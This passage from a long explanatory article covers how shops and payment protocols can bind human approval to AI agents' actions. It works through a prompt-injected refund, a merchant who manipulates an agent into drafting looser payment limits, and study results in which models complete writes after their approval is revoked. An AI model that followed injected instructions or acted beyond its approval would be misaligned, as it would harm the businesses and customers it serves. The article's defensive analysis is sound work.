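5. The custodian checks the signature, decrypts the credential, makes the refund and returns only the result to the agent.

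A thief who copies the custodian's storage gets nothing usable, and a bug that skips the signature check does not by itself release the credential. Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and prove six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protection against someone who can read the custodian's memory while credentials are briefly decrypted during an operation, requires special hardware.

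Yu and colleagues assume in their proofs that the app shows a complete description of the same data that it hashes, and they leave it to whoever deploys the protocol to ensure this. They also require the action to depend only on what Maria approved, which rules out filling in the destination afterwards.

*The Verifiable Action Card* focuses on the display for agents that work through web pages. Suppose Maria's agent used the shop's refund page in a browser instead of calling the API. Before the agent submitted the form, the browser would read the destination and amount and compare them with what Maria had typed. For request B, it would show £400 and the unfamiliar account on a card outside the page, with a warning that neither came from her and "Deny" as the default. Because the browser compares text, it can also warn about details that Maria implied but didn't type. If she had told the agent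 to "refund the damaged parcel", the card might flag £40 even though that was the right amount.

The tests compared the card with weaker arrangements over 293 trials. Attacks succeeded in 78% of attempts with no confirmation, in 72% when the confirmation repeated the web page's own label for the action, and in none with the card. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without confirmation, and the card led to no wrongful refusals.

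However, the "user" in these trials was a script that refused whenever the card gave a warning. The result shows that the software caught the attacks in the test set, but not that people would heed the warnings. The set was small, and *The Verifiable Action Card* gives its size as 24 scenarios in one place and ten in another. The design assumes a trustworthy browser on an uncompromised computer. It produces no signature, so a gateway elsewhere would have to rely on the browser's report that Maria agreed.

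### Judging by the agent's description or by the action

Kodathala and colleagues measured how the success of attacks depends on who writes the text shown to the approver. In one experiment, the agent made a harmful request but described it as the task the user had set. A simulated approver compared what it saw with the task. 54% of the attacks succeeded when the approver saw the agent's description, compared with 3% when the gateway built the display from the request. The attacks in that 3% were all actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval.

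A second simulated approver believed the agent's words whenever they were on the screen. The gateway's display made no difference for this approver, because it still included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the box and 5% without it, which is a good reason for the shop to leave the agent's explanation off Maria's phone.

The other experiment used 15 language models from nine companies as approvers. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models refused 30% of the attacks when going by the agent's description and 98% with the gateway's display. The lowest-scoring model refused 90% with the display.

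| Approver | Measure | Agent's description | Gateway-built display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, compares the screen with the task | Attacks that succeeded | 54% | 3% |
| 15 language models | Attacks refused | 30% | 98% |
| 15 language models | Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

Most of the false refusals came from dummy text in the test's messages and files, such as a placeholder where a report should have been. Only the gateway's display showed this text, and the model objected to it in 88 of the 103 false refusals. Without those cases, the false refusal rate would be about 2%. Still, a display that shows more gives an approver more to object to. If Maria's phone shows her an internal card identifier instead of the last four digits, she may well refuse a refund she asked for.

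No people took part in either experiment. The approvers were simulations or language models, and Kodathala and colleagues say their results are not evidence of how often people catch attacks. One part of the finding should still apply to people, because even a careful reader can't object to a wrong destination that the agent's description leaves out. It is still unknown how many people would notice the wrong destination if the screen showed it accurately.

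### Two companies' proposals

iProov, a biometrics company, has published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS). According to Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, it ties a provider's assertion of human presence and approval to a machine-readable action. The system pauses the action, shows it to the person, obtains proof of presence and approval, and checks the proof before continuing. iProov says that this "makes human approval verifiable." The company also calls the specification experimental, and the code published with it is only a partial implementation.

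HAPS doesn't prescribe how to prove presence. iProov's internal version uses liveness detection, but another provider could choose a weaker method. A gateway would therefore need to determine which of the five claims a particular HAPS approval supports, and whether to trust the provider that made the assertion. With a passkey, the gateway can verify the signature itself.

Proof, which verifies people's identities online, says its Know Your Agent service checks a person's identity to a US government standard called IAL2 and cryptographically binds that identity to "every action an AI agent takes on their behalf." The company can also issue the person a digital certificate. If the service works as described, it would give an outside business much better evidence of who Maria is than an email address does.

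But if software attaches Maria's verified identity to "every action" her agent takes, it also attaches it to request B, the £400 refund request she never saw. Proof says the aim is to show who authorized an agent and what they allowed it to do. That is evidence of identity and delegation, so the shop would still have to ask Maria whether she approved the refund.

### Can a language model's yes count as human approval?

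Some agents already send their approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Language models did well in the tests by Kodathala and colleagues when the display was accurate, and a model doesn't get bored after reviewing forty small refunds. Nobody has tested people on the same material, so Maria might do worse than the models.

The cryptography doesn't rule out approval by a program either, because a program with a key can sign a challenge just as a person's device can. Yu and colleagues call the approving party the authorizer rather than the user because they define the role by its function. The authorizer is typically a person with a personal device, but it can also be an agent whose own authority comes from someone else.

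Even so, a model's approval supports none of the five claims in the table, because they are all about a person. Kodathala and colleagues report that Microsoft's design for binding approvals to actions does not allow a language model's output to count as human approval. The people who chose and instructed the model did make a decision, but they made it before anyone knew about order 1183. They gave authority in advance and left the model to interpret its limits.

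The model also has a practical disadvantage because it has to be given Maria's instruction, whereas she remembers asking for £40. If the agent supplies the instruction, a hijacked agent can misreport it as easily as it can misdescribe the refund. The shop would need a record of her words that the agent can't change. The model shouldn't read the customer's email either, since the hidden line might manipulate it too.

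A reviewing model can still be very useful to a shop that treats its two answers differently. When the model flags a refund, the shop can hold it and ask Maria, so a mistaken flag takes her a few seconds to clear and doesn't block the customer's money. When the model doesn't flag a refund, it can go ahead if the shop's policy doesn't require a person's approval. Otherwise, Maria still has to approve it.

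The log should show whether a person gave fresh confirmation or the action went ahead under an existing policy, a distinction Gervais wants in the records. A refund that only the model reviewed should be logged as going ahead under policy. Recording it as "approved by Maria" would be false, even if she would have said yes.

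## How recent an approval must be and how often it can be used

Maria's signature on the £40 refund will still be mathematically valid next month, and it will pass verification both times if the agent presents it twice in the same second. The gateway therefore has to check when she approved the refund and whether the shop has already paid it.

### Login, consent, approval, check and execution

If someone claims that Maria authorized a refund "now", they could mean any of five times.

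| Moment | Time on 1 December | Where to find the time |
|---|---|---|
| Maria signs in | 08:58 | `auth_time` in the access token |
| She consents to the agent issuing refunds | 08:59 | Usually not in the token |
| She approves the £40 refund | 09:40:00 | The shop's approval record |
| The gateway checks the request | 09:40:20 | The gateway's log |
| The refund service pays | 09:40:21 | The refund service's log |

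The token's issue time (`iat`) and expiry time (`exp`), 09:00 and 10:00 in the earlier example, match none of these. If the agent program renews the token at 10:00, the new `iat` is 10:00 but `auth_time` is still 08:58. A gateway that used the new `iat` as Maria's last sign-in time would be wrong by 62 minutes.

`iat` is more useful for a token that covers only one refund. If the server issues the token as soon as Maria approves on her phone, `iat` is within seconds of the approval time. Storing the approval time separately is still safer, in case something later renews or exchanges the token.

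Clocks also differ between servers. *the iat claim and clock skew issues*, a comment on the sign-in standard OpenID Connect, quotes a rule that lets services accept a sign-in token after it expires, usually by no more than a few minutes. This leeway makes little difference to a one-hour token but could triple the life of a one-minute approval.

### A fresh login is not an approval

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines step-up authentication, which lets a service insist on a recent login. Its `max_age` parameter sets the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last responded to a login prompt.

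Suppose the shop requires a login within the last five minutes for refunds over £100, and request B arrives at 09:45.

1. The refund service reads `auth_time`, finds that the login is 47 minutes old and rejects the call. Its reply contains the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and `max_age="300"`.
2. The agent program sends Maria's browser to the authorization server with the same `max_age`.
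3. Maria signs in again, and the server issues a token with a new `auth_time`.
4. The agent program repeats request B with the new token. The service accepts it and pays out £400.

Maria saw only a login page. She was working with an agent that does need her to sign in, so she had little reason to refuse. The new token also isn't limited to this refund. At one call a second, the agent could make about 300 more calls before the login became too old.

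Step-up authentication is still a good defence against someone who has stolen a token, because the thief can't pass the new login. Bertocci and Campbell designed it for services with requirements for how and when a user signed in, such as a shopping API that wants stronger authentication for expensive items. One of their examples sets `max_age` to five seconds. This would leave a hijacked agent little time, but one that hasn't been hijacked might also miss the deadline. Bertocci and Campbell acknowledge that a service can set requirements its users can't meet. To get an approval as well, the agent program would have to include the refund's `authorization_details` in step 2, so that Maria signs in and then decides on the refund.

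### Using an approval once

A short lifetime doesn't prevent repetition, since an agent can present a five-minute approval many times in five minutes. The digest doesn't prevent it either, because two identical refunds have the same digest. So each approval needs a unique identifier, say apr-5821, and the shop needs a store of the identifiers it has already used. It must also look up the identifier and mark it as used in one indivisible (atomic) step. In a database, that can be a single command:

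```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET status = 'used'
WHERE id = 'apr-5821'
  AND status = 'approved'
  AND expires_at > now();
```

The database returns the number of rows it changed. If it changed one, the shop goes ahead with the refund. If it changed none, the approval is missing, expired, withdrawn or already used, and the shop must not start a new payment.

The following table shows what happens if the agent presents apr-5821 to two gateway servers one millisecond apart.

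| Time | Separate lists | Shared store, read and then write | Shared store, atomic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Server 1 doesn't find apr-5821 in its list | Server 1 reads "approved" | Server 1 changes one row |
| 1 ms | Server 2 doesn't find it in its own list | Server 2 reads "approved" | Server 2 changes no rows |
| 2 ms | Both servers pay | Both write "used" and pay | Only server 1 pays |
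| Total | £80 | £80 | £40 |

The mistake in the middle column is the easiest to make, because the code looks correct and passes any test that sends one request at a time. A shared store can also fail if server 2 reads from a backup copy that lags behind the main one. If the store is unreachable, the gateway has to refuse refunds, which some shops will find hard to accept.

Single use is already common in designs for agents. Kodathala and colleagues list several from 2025 and 2026, including Microsoft's, which uses up an approval when the action executes. The store doesn't need to keep identifiers forever to prevent replay, because the gateway rejects expired approvals.

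A crash between marking the approval as used and paying is harder to handle. If the shop marks the approval first, the customer may get nothing, and if it pays first, the customer may be paid twice and get £80. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) allows two solutions. One is to put the check, the marking and the effect in a single transaction, so that either all of them happen or none do. The other is for the recipient to redeem the permit atomically and then apply an idempotent effect, which changes nothing further if repeated. A shop that pays through an outside company usually can't use the first solution.

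### Retrying after a timeout

Suppose server 1 marks apr-5821 as used and sends the payment provider a request to transfer £40, but gets no reply. The shop can't tell whether the request never arrived or the provider paid and its reply got lost.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender repeats with every attempt at the same operation. The approval's identifier can serve as the key:

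1. The shop sends the refund with the key apr-5821.
2. The provider pays and stores the key, the content of the request and the result.
3. The shop hears nothing, so it sends the same request again with the same key.
4. The provider finds the key and returns the stored result without paying again. If the first request never arrived, the provider pays now.

If the key arrives with different content, such as an amount of £400, the provider refuses the request. The shop's code should choose the key, because if an agent created a new one for each attempt, every retry could become a new payment.

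The gateway can treat the agent's retries in the same way. In an example Vuppala gives in Biometric Update, the system saves an employee's access request but the reply times out. An identical retry gets the original tracking number. Vuppala recommends testing this before launch by simulating the timeout and checking that exactly one request exists. A retry like this needs no new approval, even if the old one has since expired, because the shop used the old one in time and is only finding out the result.

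Providers keep the keys for a limited time. The email service Resend keeps them for 24 hours, according to *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026). After that, the shop should look up what happened before it sends anything.

A replacement approval is riskier than a retry. If the shop assumes the first refund failed and asks Maria to approve it again, the new approval has a new identifier and therefore a new key. The delayed first request could then arrive after the second, and the customer would get £80 from two approvals that were each used once.

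The AID-Guard protocol prevents this. While the outcome is unknown, the first approval stays reserved and nobody can issue a replacement. The shop must find out the result or have the provider cancel the first request in a way that also blocks late copies. The shop may free the approval or issue one replacement only after the cancellation is confirmed.

Tong and colleagues tried this with Stripe, a payment company, in its test mode, where no real money moves. In 30 runs, Stripe cancelled the first payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it and accepted one replacement. In another 30, the cancellation and the confirmation overlapped, and in ten more the researchers' software crashed just after the cancellation. None of these runs produced a duplicate payment. The cancellation took effect first in all 30 overlapping runs, so they didn't test what happens when the payment goes through first.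 Separate trials covered payments that had succeeded before the reply was lost.

If the provider offers no such cancellation and no reliable way to look up the result, AID-Guard allows neither an automatic retry nor a replacement. Someone has to investigate while the customer waits, which is probably right when £400 is at stake but tedious when the amount is only £4.

### When something changes after the check

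The gateway approves request A at 09:40:20 and the refund service pays a second later. In that second, a colleague could cancel the refund because the customer has accepted a new parcel instead, or the customer could replace the card on the order. The gap can be much longer if the refund waits in a queue. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

The shop can close most of the gap by making the last check part of the write. Suppose the order record has a version number that increases with every change, and that it was 7 when Maria approved the refund:

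```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE approvals SET status = 'used'
  WHERE id = 'apr-5821' AND status = 'approved'
    AND expires_at > now();
UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + 40.00, version = 8
  WHERE id = 1183 AND version = 7;
INSERT INTO payments_to_send (key, order_id, amount, card)
  VALUES ('apr-5821', 1183, 40.00, 'card_52');
COMMIT;
```

The shop's code commits only if each update changed exactly one row. Otherwise it undoes everything and the approval remains unused. After a commit, another program sends the payment to the provider with its key. Maria can stop the payment by withdrawing her approval before the commit, but after that the payment is already on its way. Tong and colleagues set the same cutoff for providers that can't take part in the shop's transaction.

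The version check can't replace the approval check. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a deployment in which the owner revokes the only approval, but the software and its target stay the same. The version check still passes, so the service deploys the software against the owner's wishes.

The gateway must check that the same approval is both live and for the current version of the order, because different approvals can satisfy two separate checks. Suppose Maria approves the refund at version 7. The customer changes cards, which makes it version 8, and Maria approves the refund to the new card but then withdraws that approval. If the gateway checks for any live approval, it finds the first, and if it checks for any approval that matches version 8, it finds the second. Both checks pass, even though Maria has no live approval for version 8.

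Santos-Grueiro's rule, commit-time authorization, requires one complete justification at the moment of the write. The approval must be live and cover this exact effect, the facts it relied on must still hold, any earlier steps must be finished, and the action's route must still be permitted. Parts of different approvals can't be combined to make a valid one. Machine-checked proofs show that the rule holds in a model where every write goes through the check and the check is atomic.

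This problem has occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for three agent products in which the product ran something the approval didn't cover. In five, the product still accepted the approval after a later change, such as someone rewriting the approved script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed since the approval, but it had never covered what the product ran, which is a failure of action binding. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

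A shop also cannot rely on the agent to detect a change. Santos-Grueiro gave models tasks with an explicit rule that they could write only while the approval and its conditions still held, then changed the approval or one of its conditions partway through. Each model had 36 runs without a notice of the change and 36 with one.

| Model | Unauthorized completions without a notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
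| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 |

A fifth model, Claude Fable 5, went from 17 of 22 to 0 of 23 in the runs its provider didn't refuse. In some of the runs without a notice, the models had no way to discover the change, so the first column doesn't measure carelessness, and a well-behaved model can't replace the check. In tests with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, the model had no turn between the change and the write. The toolkit carried out all 28 writes without valid authority, and the added check stopped all 28 in matching runs.

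If approvals are in one database and orders in another, a single transaction can't cover both. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation. The approval service confirms that the approval is live and issues a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact effect. The order service uses up the permit as part of its write. If Maria withdraws her approval after the permit is issued, the refund can still go through until the permit expires, plus or minus any difference between the clocks. In tests on cloud machines, more than 95% of writes to separate records finished before a 100-millisecond permit expired, and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. A one-second permit therefore looks practical for refunds.

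### What strict checks cost

In the LangChain tests, changing a field the agent had never read caused refusals, because the approval covered the whole record's version. Maria's refund shouldn't fail because a colleague corrects a typo in the delivery notes. The shop can avoid such refusals by keeping a separate version number for the fields that matter to a refund, such as its status and the card.

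Tong and colleagues found a larger downside. They ran two models on ordinary tasks and allowed each approved call once, with exactly the expected details. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 tasks, down from 41 without the checks, and Qwen3 Max completed 25, down from 42. Most of the additional failures were calls to permitted functions with details that didn't match. But the approved calls came from the benchmark's reference answers, so the agent had to reproduce details it hadn't chosen. Maria approves the details her agent proposes, so her shop should see fewer mismatches.

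They also tested whether filtering an agent's requests beforehand makes the later checks unnecessary. They took actions that had passed existing defences and staged 20 attacks on the steps that followed, such as swapping or replaying the request. Without AID-Guard, 12 attacks caused an unsafe effect, four caused a duplicate effect, and the provider rejected the other four. With AID-Guard, none of the 20 succeeded, and all eight legitimate cases went through.

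The AID-Guard protocol slowed a typical action from 2.9 seconds to 6.8 in the prototype. Santos-Grueiro's software added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds, but that was compared with a simpler authorization check rather than no check. Since neither system has run in a real business, the delays matter less than the finding that the checks work under the failures tested.

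### Withdrawing permission

Withdrawing a single approval is easy if the shop keeps it in a shared store. When Maria presses "Cancel", the shop changes the record from "approved" to "withdrawn" unless it is already "used". If a refund tries to use the approval at the same time, the database handles the two changes in order, and only the first takes effect.

Withdrawing the agent's general permission is harder because the gateway usually checks an access token without contacting the server that issued it. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that in Microsoft's login service, an attacker who already has an access token can keep using it for up to 90 minutes, even if an administrator disables the account and revokes its sessions. The gateway could check the token with the authorization server on every call, which OAuth calls introspection, but Microsoft decided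 against this because it would add too much traffic.

The simplest alternative is a short token lifetime, which Kasselman and colleagues also recommend for agents' own credentials. Once approval is withdrawn, the authorization server refuses to renew the token, so the permission ends when the current token expires.

The other approach is to send the gateway a message. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes the Shared Signals Framework as a standard way for cooperating services to send each other signed notices of security events. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), known as CAEP, defines the events, which include a revoked session, a changed credential and a changed risk level. *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) reports that the framework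 and CAEP both became final in September 2025. CAEP has no event for withdrawing approval of a single action, so the shop still needs its own data store for that.

A message takes time to arrive. In one of Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's examples, the sender creates the message 168 seconds after the session ends. If a token lasts for time *L* and the message takes time *d*, the agent can continue for at most the shorter of *L* and *d*. If the message never arrives, the limit is *L*.

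Microsoft's tokens last an hour by default, or up to 28 hours for applications that receive revocation messages, which can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. The table shows the longest exposure if someone withdraws permission just after the agent gets a token. The sums assume the earlier rate of one £40 refund per second and no other limits on the agent.

| Token lifetime | No message arrives | Message takes 15 minutes |
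|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes, £12,000 | 5 minutes, £12,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour, £144,000 | 15 minutes, £36,000 |
| 28 hours | 28 hours, £4,032,000 | 15 minutes, £36,000 |

In the worst case, a five-minute token without messages is safer than a 28-hour token with them. Microsoft argues that the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without weakening security, since events now trigger revocation. ERNW's measurements cast doubt on this. Messages usually took effect within 10 to 40 seconds at SharePoint and Teams, but often took up to five minutes at Exchange, Microsoft's email service. ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could read, only 33 supported the messages, and seven of those issued the long-lived tokens. An application could still request an ordinary token from the 33 services.

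Microsoft's list of events that trigger a message doesn't include removing someone from a group, and Microsoft says such a change may not take effect for up to a day. If the shop gives refund rights through a "clerks" group, a manager who removes Maria from it should also revoke her sessions.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a version number that goes up whenever an agent's effective authority changes. Every request carries the number that was current when the agent got its authorization. The gateway refuses requests with an old number, so it doesn't need a list of cancelled tokens. It still has to receive each new number promptly, as it would updates to such a list, but the message is smaller.

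Delays in withdrawing an approval matter less when each approval can be used only once. A hijacked agent that holds only Maria's approval of request A can issue only one £40 refund to the customer's card, however long it takes to withdraw the approval.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Once the £400 from request B has reached the other account, withdrawing permission only prevents further refunds. To get the money back, the shop needs the recipient's cooperation, or perhaps the bank's. A sent email or a leaked customer list is worse, because people may already have read it. Santos-Grueiro excludes already disclosed information from the guarantee. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that logs written afterwards help auditors but can't prevent irreversible effects.

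The shop can instead delay the moment when an action becomes irreversible. It could hold refunds to unfamiliar accounts for an hour, keep deleted records for a month, or schedule emails a few minutes ahead so that Maria can cancel them. The delay gives people time to notice a mistake, but the approval ages in the meantime. If approvals expire after five minutes, a refund held for an hour will always fail. The shop should therefore require Maria to approve within the five minutes, allow the approval to be withdrawn during the hold, and run the final check when the hold ends.

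That check covers only what somebody has recorded. If the customer phones at 10:15 to say that the parcel was fine after all, and Maria forgets to cancel the refund, it will still pass every check at 10:40. The shop therefore has to set an approval's length partly by guessing how quickly the reasons for it will go out of date, and the approval should expire sooner if the shop can't recover the payment.

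## Authority granted in advance

Maria can't approve a refund at three in the morning, and an approval she gave before going to bed would have expired by then. Some tasks also consist mostly of waiting. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes a protocol for purchases by agents, gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000. If the agent had to reach the user for approval first, someone else might buy the tickets.

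If the agent asks Maria to approve sixty refunds during a working day, she will probably stop reading the prompts. This is the strongest objection to requiring approval for every action, and there is now some evidence of how large the effect is.

### How people respond to frequent prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

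In a controlled study, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

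Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing fewer prompts, and the testers worked in a practice environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. A shell command is also harder to read than "Refund £400 to account 7731", so Maria might do much better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is a bigger concern for the shop, because it looks like an effect of repetition and refund prompts would be repetitive too.

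Sixty-two percent of users have either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. But when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some probably just want a different approach, but they are at least reading the plan. Maria's shop might get better answers by asking her fewer, larger questions.

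Anthropic responded by changing the default. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans have started in auto mode. In this mode, the automated check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets the rest run. Manual prompts return after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

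Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the study, because the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to manual review when the agent's work affects other teams.

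In auto mode, the developer gives approval in advance by accepting the mode, and software determines what that approval covers. Nobody approves individual commands. Payment protocols also move approval earlier, but they put its limits in writing.

### Does an action within the limits count as authorized?

Standing authority is delegation given in advance for any action within stated limits. Maria's morning consent to `refunds:issue` was a crude form of it. A more careful grant might allow refunds of up to £50 each and £200 in total today.

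Organizations couldn't function without standing authority, because there would be little point in delegating if only individually considered actions counted as authorized. A clerk's company card with a £50 limit is a common example. Similarly, under agency law, which determines when one person can bind another, a principal is generally bound by what an agent does within the authority granted, even if the principal knew nothing about the particular deal.

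However, Maria had never heard of order 1183 when she agreed to the limits, so she can't have decided that this customer should get £40. The company card is also an imperfect comparison, because the clerk considers each purchase and may have to explain it to the manager. An AI agent may issue the refund without any person considering it.

Under agency law, a clerk's actual authority depends on what the clerk reasonably believes the employer wants, not just on a spending limit. A clerk who refunds a friend £40 for an undamaged parcel has exceeded that authority, even if the amount is below the limit. The company may still be bound to an outsider who reasonably relied on the clerk's apparent authority, but a customer who had planted a hidden instruction could hardly claim such reliance. The comparison with AI agents is limited because software isn't an agent in this legal sense.

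A shop can reasonably treat a refund within the limits as permitted if Maria saw the limits accurately and hasn't withdrawn them. But it has no evidence that Maria wanted this particular refund. The refund still lacks a recent enough approval from a person, and the shop has chosen not to require one.

### How AP2 records a purchase or its limits

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away. Work on a standard continues in the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

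AP2 records the user's decision in signed mandates. A closed mandate records one final purchase the user approved, while an open mandate sets limits, which AP2 calls constraints, within which an agent may buy. Each purchase needs a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which shows the companies handling the money what the agent may pay.

If the user is present, the process in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works like this:

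1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent sends the proposed mandates to a trusted surface. This is AP2's name for a trusted display that also obtains the user's consent, and no language model may run it.
3. The user sees the final cart and approves it, and the trusted surface returns two signed, closed mandates. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed cart, so neither works for a different cart.

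This is an approval of one specific action, much like Maria's approval of a refund digest.

If the user will be away, the agent proposes limits instead, and the user approves them on the trusted surface. The resulting open mandates contain the agent's public key. When the agent later finds a suitable cart, it writes the closed mandates, signs them with its private key, and sends them with the open mandates.

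Suppose Maria lets her agent buy replacement mugs from one supplier today. A shortened open payment mandate might look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "GBP", "max": 5000 },
    { "type": "payment.budget", "currency": "GBP", "max": 200.00 },
    { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence", "frequency": "ON_DEMAND" },
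    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "supplier_1", "name": "Mug Supplier" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the open checkout mandate" }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the agent's public key" },
  "exp": 1796169600
}
```

The agent may spend as often as it needs to until midnight, up to £50 at a time and £200 in total. AP2's budget applies to the whole life of a mandate, so Maria would need a new mandate each morning to get a daily limit.

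The amount range is in pence, so £50 is written as 5000, but the documentation doesn't currently give a unit for the budget. Its example, 1000.00, looks like dollars rather than cents. If one company writes the budget in pence and another reads it as pounds, the limit becomes a hundred times too high.

| Party | What it receives | What it has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout mandate | The cart is the one it signed, and fits any limits on items and merchants |
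| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Payment mandate | The amount, payee and other details fit any limits, before it releases a payment credential |
| Merchant's payment processor | Payment credential | The credential is for this cart |

The merchant and the credential provider also verify the signatures. All these checks must run in ordinary code, even if the company uses a language model elsewhere. A verifier that doesn't recognize a constraint must treat it as failed. It can then request that the user return and approve the closed mandates directly.

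In one of AP2's two trust models, the agent's provider, rather than the user, signs the mandate after obtaining consent through its own trusted surface. The merchant then relies on the provider's assurance that a person agreed, which is weaker evidence than a signature from Maria's own passkey.

AP2 covers purchases, so Maria's shop would have to define new mandate types for refunds, but the same pattern would work. An open refund mandate with a £50 maximum would make the gateway refuse request B, whatever the hidden line in the email led the model to do. AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and the protocol relies on the mandate's limits to cap the damage.

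### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google have introduced a similar framework called Verifiable Intent. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* labels it a draft, version 0.1. According to Legal Context Protocol, a website that summarizes it, a record has up to three layers:

1. An issuer signs a credential that ties the consumer's identity to a means of payment. It lasts about a year.
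2. The consumer signs the authorization, which can limit amounts, types of merchant and dates. It lasts about 15 minutes for an immediate purchase and between a day and 30 days if the agent will act alone.
3. If the agent acts alone, it signs the action it took.

The second and third layers roughly match AP2's open and closed mandates. The main difference is in the first layer, because AP2 also accepts a mandate that the agent's provider vouches for. The FIDO Alliance describes a biometric step that links the person to the later purchase. For an autonomous purchase, that step can only be evidence that the person agreed to the limits, perhaps 30 days earlier. Mastercard intends the framework to work with several agent protocols and other payment networks.

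### When the signed limits aren't what the user wanted

Standing authority depends on well-chosen limits, and in AP2 the agent drafts them. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied what can go wrong before anyone signs. They divided an AP2 transaction into five phases, described five ways to deploy the protocol, and listed 48 threats. Eight scored as high-risk in at least one deployment. Since no complete public deployment existed, they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

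In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50, and a malicious merchant obtains authority for $80:

1. The agent includes a smaller agent that compares proposed limits with the user's request. A software update has weakened its instructions, so it now accepts differences that seem justified.
2. The merchant's terms say that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "authorization headroom".
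3. The merchant's quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and doesn't name a payee. The agent copies this into the open mandate, which now has an $80 maximum and no restriction on who gets paid.
4. The trusted surface shows the $80 maximum and the missing restriction, but describes them as headroom for checkout. The user sees no warning and approves.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs.

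Every signature is valid, and the $80 charge is within the limits the user approved. Aviv and colleagues want the trusted surface to show the exact maximum, state plainly when the payee is unrestricted, and refuse a maximum above the user's own limit. That would stop the attack, but the trusted surface would have to get the user's $50 limit from a source other than the agent. Maria's shop would have the same problem, which it could avoid by having her choose the limits on a form, so that no agent has to translate her words.

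Another demonstration leaves the mandate unchanged. A merchant's competitor gives its tool almost the same name as the merchant's quotation tool, so some requests go to the competitor. The competitor returns correct prices but learns the transaction identifiers, then uses them to call functions reserved for the credential provider.

The number of high-risk threats depends partly on the scoring system. Each score is the average of a general severity rating and a rating for agent-specific features, such as autonomy, and scores of 7.0 or above count as high. Poisoned merchant text scores 7.2, while reuse of a mandate by several agents scores 6.7, which counts as medium. A shop with a large refund budget might well worry more about reuse than about poisoned text.

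### When each check passes but the transaction is wrong

An agent's payment passes through several companies, each of which checks only its own part. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, looked for gaps between these checks in AP2 and three other protocols. They used Tamarin, the proof tool that Kodathala and colleagues used for approvals, and treated the agent as untrusted.

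They fixed each question before running the tool. Many of the questions have the same form, which for Maria's refund would be:

```
if    Paid(order, amount, account) happens at time i
then  Approved(order, amount, account) happened at some time j < i
```

Tamarin can prove the statement for every possible sequence of events in the model or find a sequence that breaks it. When Jiang and colleagues found a real violation, they added the smallest missing rule to the model and ran the proof again.

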